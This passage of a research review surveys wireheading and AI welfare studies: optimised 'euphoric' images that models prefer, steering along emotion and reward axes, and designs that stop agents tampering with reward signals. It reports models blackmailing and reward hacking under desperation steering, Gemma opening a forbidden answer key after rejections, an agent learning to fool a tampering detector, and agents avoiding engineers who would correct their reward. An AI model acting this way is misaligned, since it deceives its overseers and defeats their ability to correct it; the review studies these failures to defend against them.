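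These images look like coloured static to people, but models describe them as showing kittens, baby pandas, or a smiling woman holding a laughing baby. When a model ranked 30 images together with 644 written descriptions, the euphoric images ranked above 97 to 100 per cent of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured". The images also raised the share of positive experiences on the wellbeing index from 79.3 to 96.3 per cent, with no meaningful loss on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

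No life depended on the choices over saving a life or curing cancer, though they sound alarming. A model that ranks an image above the words "cancer is cured" may be comparing what it is like to process each input, not deciding whether patients should live. The Center for AI Safety takes such choices as evidence that models have preferences alien to human values, and warns that blindly maximising those preferences is unlikely to produce outcomes people want. The warning holds on either interpretation, because a system built to maximise this score would have a reason to produce static and none to cure cancer.

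Up to this point, the researchers did all the optimising. The models supplied the scores but did not look for the inputs and had no method for making them.

### Choosing the euphoric again and again

In another experiment, each model chose repeatedly among four options that looked the same. Each option showed it an image from a different pool: euphoric images, good natural images, poor natural images, or dysphoric images, which the researchers had optimised for a low score. The model had to sample every option in the first four rounds and could then choose freely. Random choice would select the euphoric pool 25 per cent of the time.

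| Model | Share of 100 rounds in which it chose the euphoric pool |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% |

These models learned which option led to the euphoric images and kept choosing it, so the images affected their behaviour as well as their stated preferences. The Center for AI Safety calls this addiction-like. However, repeatedly choosing a favourite is ordinary when it requires no real sacrifice, and these models gave up only the other three kinds of image, whereas the self-depriving rats gave up food and water. A better test of addiction would make the model sacrifice something it otherwise pursues, such as success at a task, and would check whether its demand for the images grew with exposure.

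Ren and colleagues tested whether models would comply with requests they normally refuse in exchange for euphorics. They offered a euphoric image as a reward, a dysphoric image as a threat, or a neutral image for comparison. Models complied most often in the euphoric condition and least often in the dysphoric one. But according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, the effect was usually no more than 10 percentage points and in most cases below 5. That is large enough to interest an attacker, but far too small to suggest that a model will do anything to get a euphoric. The guide adds that safety training may still take priority over such trades in current models, and that this could change as models act more independently.

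### A trick, a preference or a benefit?

The method for making the images comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a neural network give a wrong answer. A euphoric image might therefore score highly only because the search found an error in the model. In that case, the score is no more reliable than the robot's gauge reading 90 per cent while someone presses on the wire.

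Some of the evidence counts against the idea that the search only found a flaw in one measure. The researchers optimised only the forced choices, but the model's self-reports also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, its open-ended writing became more cheerful, and it became less likely to end a conversation. A flaw in the forced-choice measure alone should not have changed the others. A euphoric image made for one model also does little to another. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* contrasts this with adversarial images for classifiers, which often work on several networks. But errors can also be peculiar to one model, so the lack of transfer doesn't settle whether the images exploit an error.

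A better explanation for the images may be that the model misperceives them and values what it thinks it sees. If it perceives the static as an intense mixture of kittens and smiling babies, its choices, self-reports and tone should all change as they would for a very pleasant picture. Saccharin misleads animals in a similar way. On this account, the preference is real in that it guides behaviour, but what the model prefers isn't in the image. The texts need a different explanation because their content is plain. Models give pleasant domestic scenes a surprisingly high value compared with medical breakthroughs.

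None of this shows that a euphoric benefits the model. An engineer can check the warehouse robot's battery reading against its actual charge, but nobody knows what to check a language model's utility score against. *Position: AI Welfare Is Bullshit* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes this a general objection, using "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of indifference to the truth. As *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument, the same development process shapes both the model and the indicators of its welfare, so developers' ordinary decisions can create or suppress the evidence. And if the indicators are wrong, no failure elsewhere will expose the error.

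Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare needs only to explain and predict behaviour. If training removed one sign of distress and left everything else unchanged, they would conclude that there had never been such a state. This is a good defence of the measures as tools for prediction, but it means giving up the claim that a high score shows that a model is doing well in any sense that matters morally.

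In an interview with Gioino, the philosopher Jeff Sebo points out that a language model usually plays a character, the helpful assistant, so its apparent feelings may be the system's own or may only represent what such an assistant would feel. He warns against "hitting the wrong target" by taking the character's interests at face value instead of asking what, if anything, is good or bad for the system behind it. A developer who trained a model to play a more contented assistant could raise every measure above without doing the system any good. Ren also accepts that models may have learned from human ratings to sound grateful when users thank them and distressed when users attack them.

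### Adding a constant to happiness

Thomas's *Qualia Optimization* (2025) considers what would happen if designers wrote the quality of an agent's experience into their objective. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience. Thomas assumes, for the sake of argument, that artificial agents have them, and asks the designer to choose a learning algorithm and an interface with the environment that do well on two scores:

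- p, the agent's performance at its task
- q, the quality of its experience

The designer tries to raise q on behalf of the agent, which doesn't try to raise it itself. The difficulty is finding a formula for q that the designer cannot satisfy by cheating.

Thomas starts by setting q equal to the reward the agent receives. A designer can then add a constant c to every reward and subtract it wherever the algorithm uses the reward. The prediction error, for instance, becomes

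δ = (R − c) + γV(next) − V(now),

where R already includes the bonus. The two changes cancel, so the agent learns and behaves exactly as before. But in a task that never ends, its discounted return has risen by c/(1 − γ). With c at 10 and γ at 0.99, that is an extra 1,000 points of supposed happiness for an agent that computes the same things in the same order.

The trick amounts to relabelling. The same eight bits in a computer can stand for 164, −36 or 37, depending on the convention for reading them. If experience depends on what a system computes, as most defenders of machine consciousness think, changing the convention can't improve it. Thomas therefore requires q to stay the same under any reversible relabelling of the agent's perceptions, memories and actions. Total reward and total prediction error both fail this test. The fitted utilities in *AI Wellbeing* have a similar weakness,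 which is why their zero point matters so much.

Mutual information, which measures how much information one variable provides about another, passes the test. So does reinforcement, measured by how much more probable an action becomes after learning, because relabelling an action does not change its probability. One of Thomas's students modified PPO and another algorithm to favour reinforcement, sometimes with little loss of performance. Passing the test shows that relabelling cannot inflate a measure, but it does not show that the measure has anything to do with feeling good. Thomas ends without a formula he considers satisfactory.

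The interface creates another loophole, because the designer can use it to change what the agent perceives. If the interface is unrestricted, the designer could use it to give the task to a second agent and keep the first in a pleasant simulation. Both scores would be high, and the first agent would in effect be living in Nozick's experience machine. Thomas therefore removes the interface from the problem, so the designer can change only the algorithm.

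### An internal axis for success and failure

Researchers can also alter a language model's internal state, whereas relabelling changes nothing inside an agent. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A pattern in these numbers, called a direction, may correspond to a concept. Researchers can measure how strongly the direction is present. They can also add more of it while the model runs, which is called steering.

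In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) looked for a direction in models' activations that was connected with reward. They trained several models to move through a maze of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. A triangular ruler brought positive reward, a card index negative reward, and a receipt neither. They then compared the models' activations on moves that led to positive reward with those on moves that led to negative reward.

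The punishment direction made words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it aligned with negative emotion concepts. When the researchers steered models with it on tasks unrelated to the maze, the models reported feeling worse, became less certain, refused harmless requests, and kept going back over their reasoning. The reward direction had the opposite effects and pointed nearly the opposite way, so the two form a single axis. The results held when the researchers swapped the roles of the emoji, and steering also worked on models that had never seen the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning uses an axis that already exists in the model.

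The researchers chose the rewards and did the steering, while the learning algorithm used the axis. None of the models tried to raise its own position on the axis, so the finding does not show that training on reward makes a model want to feel better.

The axis also tracks whether a model is succeeding. Models shift towards the reward end when they answer a mathematics or general knowledge question correctly, and towards the punishment end when they answer wrongly, even among answers given with similar confidence. Optimising the axis is therefore risky, because a designer who pushes a model up it to improve its mood may also mislead the model into registering success. Steering models towards the reward end raised their confidence whether or not they were right.

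Suppose that wrong answers average −1 on the axis and right answers +1, and that a model rechecks its work whenever the value falls below 0. If a designer adds 1.5 to every value, wrong answers average +0.5 and the model mostly stops rechecking. The gap between right and wrong answers is still 2, so the model could in principle learn a new threshold. If the designer instead trains the model until its activations on failed attempts match those on successful ones, the gap disappears, so no new threshold would work, and failing would feel the same as succeeding, in whatever functional sense the model feels anything.

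This argument suggests that a sound intervention should meet two conditions. It should change several indicators of welfare together, because a model that only writes more cheerfully may be otherwise unchanged. It should also preserve the model's ability to tell when it is failing. These conditions tend to conflict. Telling a model to be cheerful is unlikely to damage its judgement of its own work, but it may change only the wording. Acting directly on the axis changes many indicators at once and could damage that judgement.

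### Desperate models and rule-breaking

Safety gives designers another reason to optimise a model's measured wellbeing. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used them to steer the model. Jhaveri and colleagues report that, in that study, steering towards desperation raised the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22 to 72 per cent, and the rate of reward hacking from 5 to 70 per cent. They argue that the model's goals and its understanding of the situation had not changed, so goals alone can't explain its misconduct. That is plausible but hard to verify, because a desperate model may also judge its situation differently.

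Anthropic's researchers describe the model as having "functional emotions". In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) assess this claim against what emotions do in living things. Emotions affect which events seem relevant or threatening, reorganise attention, speed up decisions and prepare the body to act. The blackmail result shows that one direction can strongly affect behaviour, which is only part of what emotions do.

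Steering can also exaggerate what happens in normal use. When Tagliabue and colleagues steered models along a pain-related direction, the models chose to harm the user in 25 to 75 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 4 per cent without steering. Conversations that naturally raised activation along the same direction never led to a harmful choice.

Jhaveri and colleagues therefore tested an open model, Gemma 3 27B, without steering it. They repeatedly rejected its answers, then gave it a chance to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. After seven rejections it misbehaved in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent after seven neutral replies. Almost all the increase came from reading the answer key. Internal measures of frustration and desperation helped predict which runs would involve misbehaviour. Steering Gemma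 towards desperation did not make it misbehave more, but the steering was weak, so this is only slight evidence that desperation was not the cause.

The researchers then trained copies of Gemma to try to reduce its frustration. They never used a frustration score as the training target, which made the score harder to game. They trained some copies on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, with calm or neutral commentary, and trained some of these to find and fix planted errors as well. They trained another copy to play a joyful character, and another on invented documents that presented failure more positively. To compare the copies fairly, they had each one continue the same conversations, which the original model had begun.

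| Training | Frustration (0–10 scale) | Misbehaviour | Extra misbehaviour caused by rejection | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm commentary, error practice | −1.47 | −18.5 points | No clear change | +3.3 to +5.5 points |
| Neutral commentary, error practice | −0.68 | −16.3 points | No clear change | About the same |
| Calm commentary only | −0.77 | −11.7 points | No clear change | −2.0 to −3.2 points |
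| Joyful character | −2.02 | −29.2 points | −12.5 points | −5.2 points |
| Documents about failure | −1.19 | −39.1 points | −18.7 points | −22.7 points |

Every copy was less frustrated and misbehaved less than the original. But only the last two became less sensitive to rejection in particular, and those two were also the worst at repairing errors in a separate arithmetic test. The joyful copy caught 24.5 per cent of planted errors, compared with 40.5 per cent for the original. The copy that had read the documents missed more errors than the original and also flagged more correct solutions for fixing (21 per cent, compared with 10 per cent).

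This is the conflict we would expect from the two conditions. But the result comes from one model, with only one training run for each of the two damaging methods. Practice at fixing errors seems to have protected Gemma's judgement, since the copies with that practice repaired errors at least as well as the original. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that designers should calibrate functional welfare rather than maximise it. A very low state may encourage cheating, and they expect a very high one to encourage flattery and too much compliance.

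### When a model can change its own state

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, asked whether models act on the valence of their internal states (how positive or negative they are) when it doesn't show in the text. They made a steering direction by taking a model's average activations on passages about states such as contentment and relief, then subtracting its average activations on passages about states such as distress and dread.

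In their main experiment, the researchers have an unsteered model write six short descriptions of each of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They then run the finished text through the model again, steering it only during the passages about one zone. The words stay the same, but the steering changes the model's cache, which stores the results of processing earlier text. Finally, they turn the steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

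Positive steering made a model more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made it less likely, in proportion to the strength of the steering. The effect was clear in five of seven open models. Steering along random directions had much smaller effects. In OLMo-2-32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training, the effect was almost absent at first and appeared mainly when they trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The valence direction had hardly changed since the earliest version, so training seems to have connected an existing representation to the model's choices.

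However, the model may not have been acting on how *it* felt. When the text described visits by a person called Maya, steering those passages moved the model's own choice about as much as before. It also changed the model's prediction of what a third person would choose, even though that person had visited neither zone. The steering seems to have made the model treat the zone as good or bad for everyone, which is a weaker result than the model having a stake in its own state.

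In these tests the researchers controlled the state throughout. In the last one, they gave OLMo-2-32B two tools. One applied an "adjustment" to its next response, at a strength it could choose, and the other cleared any adjustment. The adjustment was positive, negative or random steering. The researchers had already exposed the model to it, but told the model nothing about its effect. They also imposed the steering by default from the second of eight rounds onwards. They ran 200 conversations in each condition.

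| Steering imposed | Share of rounds in which the model cleared it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | About 35% |
| Negative, half strength | About 21% |
| Random direction | About 7% |
| Positive | 4–5% |

The model rarely gave itself positive steering. After exposure to positive steering at full strength, it used the steering tool at the first opportunity in 13.5 per cent of conversations. Models that had received no steering used the tool in 10 per cent, probably just to test what it did, and the difference is well within chance.

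This is the most direct test here of whether a language model will wirehead, and OLMo mostly did not. The result seems to conflict with other models' choice of euphoric images in most rounds, but those models had to pick one of four options each time, while OLMo could ignore the tool. The positive steering may also have been less attractive than an image optimised for 500 steps.

The model undid the researchers' tampering with its state when it cleared the negative steering, as if the warehouse robot had pushed a loose wire back into place. This is not wireheading in the usual sense. A harder test would let a model clear a bad state that correctly reflects its own failure.

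Berg and Kaiser describe a study by Black and Bloom (2026) that comes close. Two Qwen models could steer themselves with directions for states such as calm, anxiety, focus and creativity. They did not normally do so during tasks, but sometimes did after a simulated user had repeatedly rejected their work. A model that makes itself calm then may be suppressing an accurate signal, while one that chooses focus may be trying to do the work better.

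## Which designs keep the signal tied to what it measures?

A model that steers itself towards calm after failing at a task may break the link between a signal and the condition it tracks, as the warehouse robot does when it presses on its gauge. Designers can try to protect that link by changing what the agent plans for, so that it no longer benefits from breaking the link. Or they can change the system around the agent, so that it either cannot break the link or is worse off if it does.

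### Judging plans by the present reward function

A standard agent scores each future step with the reward function that will be installed at that step. It can therefore gain by first installing a more generous one. Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for programs that can rewrite themselves, in which the agent scores the whole plan with the function installed now. They call it current-reward-function optimisation. Let S₂, S₃ and so on be the future states of the world and Θ₁, Θ₂, Θ₃ the reward functions installed at each step. At step 1, the standard agent maximises

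R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

while the modified agent maximises

R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

Suppose the battery robot has a deficit of 0.8 and considers lowering its set point to its present charge. A standard agent would collect 0.64 for this, because the rewritten program would compute a drive of zero. But if the robot judges the plan with its present program, which still measures from the old set point, the drive doesn't fall and the plan earns nothing. Charging earns 0.60, so the robot charges. Pressing on the loose wire, however, gives the present program a false reading without changing the program itself. The program computes a drive of zero from that reading, which earns 0.64, so the robot still prefers the wire to the dock.

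The remedy also does not settle how the agent treats engineers who want to change its reward function. Suppose an engineer wants to lower the set point to 80 per cent to spare the battery. If the robot foresees how the new function will change its later actions, it has a reason to avoid her, because those actions will score worse by its present function. It has no such reason if it plans as if its present function will govern all its future actions. Everitt and colleagues show the difference in their grid of rocks and diamonds, where the reward function wrongly favours rocks until the user corrects it. The agent that foresees the change avoids the user and gathers rocks, while the one that ignores it lets the correction happen and gathers diamonds. However, the second agent would not protect its reward function from accidental changes either.

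Both versions assume that nobody else reacts to the agent's reward function. If others can inspect the function, the agent may want to rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts the idea to ordinary learning algorithms, using agents that protect what they have learned to value. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies' behaviour using its current value estimates, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated robots, ordinary learners exploited a flaw planted in the reward, while agents using this method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

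The agents needed some early experience free of exploits. In one grid, 300 training steps in a version without the flaw were enough for all ten agents, and the check gave no protection without them. Clean data may explain much of the benefit, since agents that kept their first learned reward model and used no check matched agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In another grid, which closely resembles the loose wire, the agent has to water tomatoes, and stepping into a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The check worked there only when the researchers supplied a model of the world that tracked the real tomatoes.

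### Rewarding beliefs instead of readings

Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that the reward function should use the agent's belief about the true state rather than the latest reading. Everitt and colleagues show that this can remove the motive to falsify readings, because an agent that knows it has falsified a reading will not believe it.

Suppose the robot thinks its battery is nearly empty with a probability of 95 per cent and full with a probability of 5 per cent. A working gauge shows "full" for 99 per cent of full batteries and 1 per cent of empty ones. If the gauge now shows "full", Bayes' rule raises the probability of a full battery to

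(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01),

or about 84 per cent. But if the robot has just pressed on the wire and knows what this does, it expects "full" whether the battery is full or empty. The reading tells it nothing, the probability stays at 5 per cent, and pressing earns no reward.

However, the robot has to learn what the wire does from readings, and the reading is the same whether pressing charges the battery or only fools the gauge. The difference appears only later, when the motors of a robot that fooled its gauge slow down and stop, and a robot that has stopped can no longer learn. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent trained to predict its observations has a reason to represent progress on a task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress.

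*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that without some assumption about which readings to trust, no amount of learning helps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and can be corrupted in any way, then for every possible world there is another in which the agent observes exactly the same things but the true reward is 1 minus what it was. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same in both, and a policy that averages 0.9 in one averages 0.1 in the other. Even when only a few states have corrupt rewards, an agent that tries to infer the true reward can do almost as badly as possible, because it may settle on a corrupt state that looks best.

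Designers also have to interpret the agent's beliefs. One version of a model might store 90 per cent confidence in a full battery as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first version would then reward the robot for believing its battery was empty. This is a serious practical obstacle for neural networks, whose internal states are much harder to read. If designers overcome it, they can combine belief-based rewards with the version of the present-function rule that ignores future changes. Under the assumptions above, the agent then has no motive to tamper with the function or its input.

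### Treating reward as evidence

In value reinforcement learning, the remedy that Everitt and Hutter propose, the agent doesn't try to maximise reward. It uses reward to learn which utility function is the true one, where a utility function u assigns a value u(s) to each state s. As the second chess example showed, this is not enough, because the player may plan to fabricate evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent's actions by comparing two of its beliefs:

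- B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s, taking any tampering into account.
- C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of s is r, given the agent's uncertainty about which utility function is correct.

The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. In words, the agent must expect to see the rewards it would expect from an honest signal.

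In the chess example, the player thinks there is a one-third chance that losing is worth +1. If it loses on purpose with its sensor stuck at +1, it is certain to observe +1, so B is 1 while C is 1/3, and the rule forbids the plan. Everitt and Hutter compare breaking the rule to looking in the fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. They prove that for every permitted action, the reward cancels out of the calculation. The action's value is then the average of u(s), weighted by how likely each state is and how likely each utility function is to be correct. Losing is worth −1/3 and a neutral position 0, so the player aims for the neutral position. It can still learn from its rewards, but it cannot choose in advance what it will learn.

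With this test, a designer does not have to list the forbidden kinds of tampering, which is an advantage over sealing known weak points. But the test misses some tampering. In the neutral position, where both utility functions give 0, a sensor stuck at 0 produces exactly the expected reward. The agent gains nothing by jamming the sensor there, but it might do so by accident.

The rule also requires B and C to agree wherever the signal has not been tampered with. Everitt and Hutter suggest calibrating C on a few states the designer knows are free of tampering. In their toy simulation, with ten candidate utility functions and seven reward levels, two well-chosen states were enough, and under most settings the agent then considered only states with a working sensor. A robot with learned, approximate beliefs would rarely find the two probabilities exactly equal. If its designer allows small differences,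 the robot may be able to tamper within them, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how sensitive their result is to such approximations.

Everitt and colleagues describe another way to stop an agent from influencing what it is taught to pursue. The agent pursues the reward function that the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. It then gains nothing by manipulating the user, but it may still have an incentive to interrogate her forcefully for information. It may also ignore a correction that she would not have made under the harmless policy.

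### Assuming the worst about where reward comes from

An agent that is unsure whether its reward follows the gauge or the battery could assume whichever is worse for its plan. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that keeps many models of the world and gives each a probability. It collects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.99. It then chooses the policy π with the highest value in the worst of those models:

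the π that maximises the minimum of V(π, ν) over the collected models ν,

where V(π, ν) is the discounted reward the agent expects from π if ν is correct.

Suppose the battery robot has two models, one in which reward follows the gauge and one in which it follows the actual charge. Charging earns 0.60 in both. Pressing on the wire earns 0.64 in the first and nothing in the second. An ordinary agent presses if it is more than about 94 per cent sure of the first model, and it can become sure by trying the wire once. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.99 assigns pressing the lower of its two values, zero, so it drives to the dock.

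The robot is protected as long as it gives the honest model a probability of at least 1 per cent. Because it never presses the wire, it doesn't get the evidence that would rule that model out. But a bump on a rough floor could supply the same evidence. If the reading and the reward once jumped with no charge added, the robot would no longer find the honest model credible and would have a reason to press the wire.

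Pessimism makes an agent reluctant to try anything new. Cohen and Hutter therefore let it hand decisions to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe, when the mentor seems likely to do much better. They prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that it asks for help less and less often. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, for a large class of events. The probability that it does so is at most

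(1 − β)/k,

where k depends on the event and on how probable the agent thought the true world was at the start. If k is 0.001, β has to be 0.99999 to bring this limit down to 1 per cent.

The theorem is attractive because it covers disasters nobody knows how to describe in advance. It doesn't protect against anything that has already happened, or that the mentor does. No computer could run the fully general agent, and Cohen and Hutter offer no experiments. They describe their argument about wireheading as informal, and write that such reassurances need more rigour than warnings do.

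### Sealing, pricing and separating

The most obvious measure is to put the signal out of the agent's reach. This worked for Metoyer's agents, which solved far more seeds when they had no reset. But an agent can still reach the signal by any route that no one has sealed. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working as agents become more capable.

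A designer can instead penalise access to the signal, which worked when Metoyer put a penalty on each press of the reset. Outside such an experiment, the designer needs a tampering detector. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested one in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, using simulated three-dimensional rooms where agents collect apples. The distance between two movable blocks stores the feedback, so an agent can change it by pushing a block.

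The researchers trained a neural network to detect tampering, and it missed no cases in an agent it had not been trained on. They then penalised a new agent according to the detector's output and ended the episode whenever the detector was more than 50 per cent sure. This agent eventually learned to move both blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed. The agent tampered without being stopped in 46 per cent of episodes. A detector that works well on existing agents may fail on an agent trained against it.

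Uesato and colleagues had more success by separating what the agent does from what it learns from. At each step the agent picks an action to carry out and, independently, a query, which is an action it only asks about. An evaluator gives the query an approval score for its overall consequences, and the agent learns only from that score. It uses the REINFORCE rule, without a baseline:

change in θ = α × (approval + c) × ∇ log π(query),

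where c is whatever the agent's actual action has added to the feedback by tampering.

Suppose pressing on the wire adds 10 to every approval score. An ordinary agent gets the extra 10 whenever it presses, so it learns to press. With separate queries, the extra 10 goes to whichever action the robot is asking about at that moment, which may be pressing or charging. The query doesn't depend on the action the robot takes, so the effect of the extra 10 averages out to zero and the robot has no tendency to learn to press.

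| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with penalties from the detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector probably did not increase tampering, since tampering rates under ordinary reward varied by about 20 points between runs. Most of the drop in tampering came when agents switched to approval, before the queries were separated. Those agents optimized only the current step's score, so they had no incentive to set up later chances to tamper. Separating the queries then reduced tampering to the rate of agents that could gain nothing from it.

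The proof assumes that tampering changes the feedback on all queries equally. It fails if an agent can make the evaluator favour one answer, for instance by persuading an engineer that pressing on wires is good maintenance. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true reward, which a designer usually doesn't have.

Africa and Ting's Honest condition is a simpler form of separation, in which a language model grades its own answer but the grade doesn't set the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* warns that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model might inflate its grades to win people's trust or to influence which data its developers use to train later models.

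### Checking the signal against the world

Checking one reading against others helps only if the designer can assume something about which readings are sound, such as a limit on how many are corrupt. Without such an assumption, the mirror-world problem remains, because all the readings could be corrupt in a consistent way. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove that if at most q viewpoints are corrupt, an agent that can observe a state's reward from more than 2q viewpoints can recover the true reward by majority vote. The agent therefore needs three viewpoints if one may be corrupt and five if two may be. With only two viewpoints, one of them corrupt, it would not know which to believe.

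The battery robot could have a voltage gauge, a meter that counts the current flowing in and out, and an estimate based on distance driven. Suppose the true charge is 20 per cent and the robot presses on the gauge's wire, so the gauge reads 90 while the other two give 19 and 22. Pressing would still raise the average of the three to about 44, but the median is 22, so a robot that uses the median gains almost nothing. The median helps only if the three are independent, because if they all pass through one circuit board, a single fault there can corrupt all of them.

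The same paper proves that a single trusted viewpoint is also enough, even if all the others may be corrupt. In practice, an engineer could regularly test the robot's battery with her own meter and reset the reading to the true value, which ties the signal to the battery's actual state again.

Under the fall-in-drive rule, the correction subtracts whatever drive the robot had concealed. If the robot presses on the wire and then runs flat, the correction is −1, or −0.9ⁿ after discounting if it comes n steps later. Pressing and never charging therefore returns 0.64 − 0.9ⁿ, compared with 0.60 for charging at once, so charging is better if the correction comes within 30 steps. If the robot first has to drive for two steps while its deficit grows to 0.9, charging returns only about 0.46, as calculated earlier, and is better only if the correction comes within 16 steps.

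These figures assume that the correction counts even after the robot has stopped. Otherwise, the robot could escape the penalty by running flat. A robot that can predict the checks might press on the wire and charge just in time for each one. Irregular checks would make this harder, but the robot would still have a reason to keep the engineer away, so she must be able to check it without its cooperation.

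The table compares the remedies by the kind of tampering they discourage and the agents on which researchers have tested them.

| Remedy | Rewriting the reward program | Pressing on the wire | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present reward function | Yes | No | Learning agents in grids and simulated robot bodies |
| Rewards based on beliefs | No, unless combined with the rule above | Yes, if the beliefs are accurate | Theory |
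| Reward as evidence | Yes | Yes | A simulation with 20 states |
| Pessimism | While an honest model stays credible | While an honest model stays credible | Theory |
| Sealing | Only if sealed | Only if sealed | PPO agents in grids |
| Pricing | Only if detected | Only if detected | PPO agents in grids; agents in 3D rooms |
| Separate feedback | If all feedback shifts equally | If all feedback shifts equally | Agents in 3D rooms; two small language models |
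| Several measures | No | If most of them stay accurate | Theory |
| Re-anchoring | If it also restores the program | If the check comes soon enough | Theory |

Few of these remedies do much about farming, which leaves both the program and the reading intact. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their check would let an agent farm a reward it had already learned to value. Changing the formula is the better fix, as it was for the crude battery rule.

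### Does an agent need access to its own signal?

An agent cannot look after itself without information about its own condition, as Grimbly and colleagues' forager illustrated. An agent with several needs also has to compare them. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), the reward for meeting one need depends on how far the others are from their set points, so an agent that couldn't sense its thirst would misjudge the value of eating. A form of separation that hid these readings from the agent would therefore defeat their purpose.

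But an agent can read a signal without being able to change it or being rewarded according to it. The battery robot can plan its route using a gauge that it cannot alter. A language model can likewise assess its own work while something else sets its reward. This preserves the model's ability to tell when it is failing, which is a condition for changing its mood safely, as discussed under welfare interventions. Separating the assessment from the reward doesn't by itself make the assessment accurate. Llama's self-grades for summaries were still too high in the Honest condition, so designers would also have to train the assessment against checked results.

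Giving the reward function its own sensor creates a less obvious risk, because it removes the drawback that input tampering had for the robot, described earlier. The robot can falsify the sensor that sets its reward and still use the other to find its way to the dock. A separate reward sensor is therefore safer than a shared one if its seal holds, but may be more dangerous if the seal fails. A designer who is unsure of the seal should at least compare the two sensors regularly.

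The objection is strongest when maintenance includes the sensors. Batteries age and gauges drift, so a robot that works for weeks without an engineer may have to recalibrate its own gauge. It then needs permission to alter the gauge, which is also what a wireheading robot would do. If the robot can reach someone, it could describe each proposed change and wait for approval. Uesato and colleagues use a similar arrangement to explain their method, though they consider it impractical to use for every action. It might be practical here because recalibration is rare.

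When out of contact, the robot would have to rely on its other sensors. Its designer could let it adjust only one of its three gauges at a time, and only towards the value on which the other two agree. The robot could then correct ordinary drift, but it could not make a gauge show a full battery when the battery was empty, unless it had already corrupted the other two gauges.
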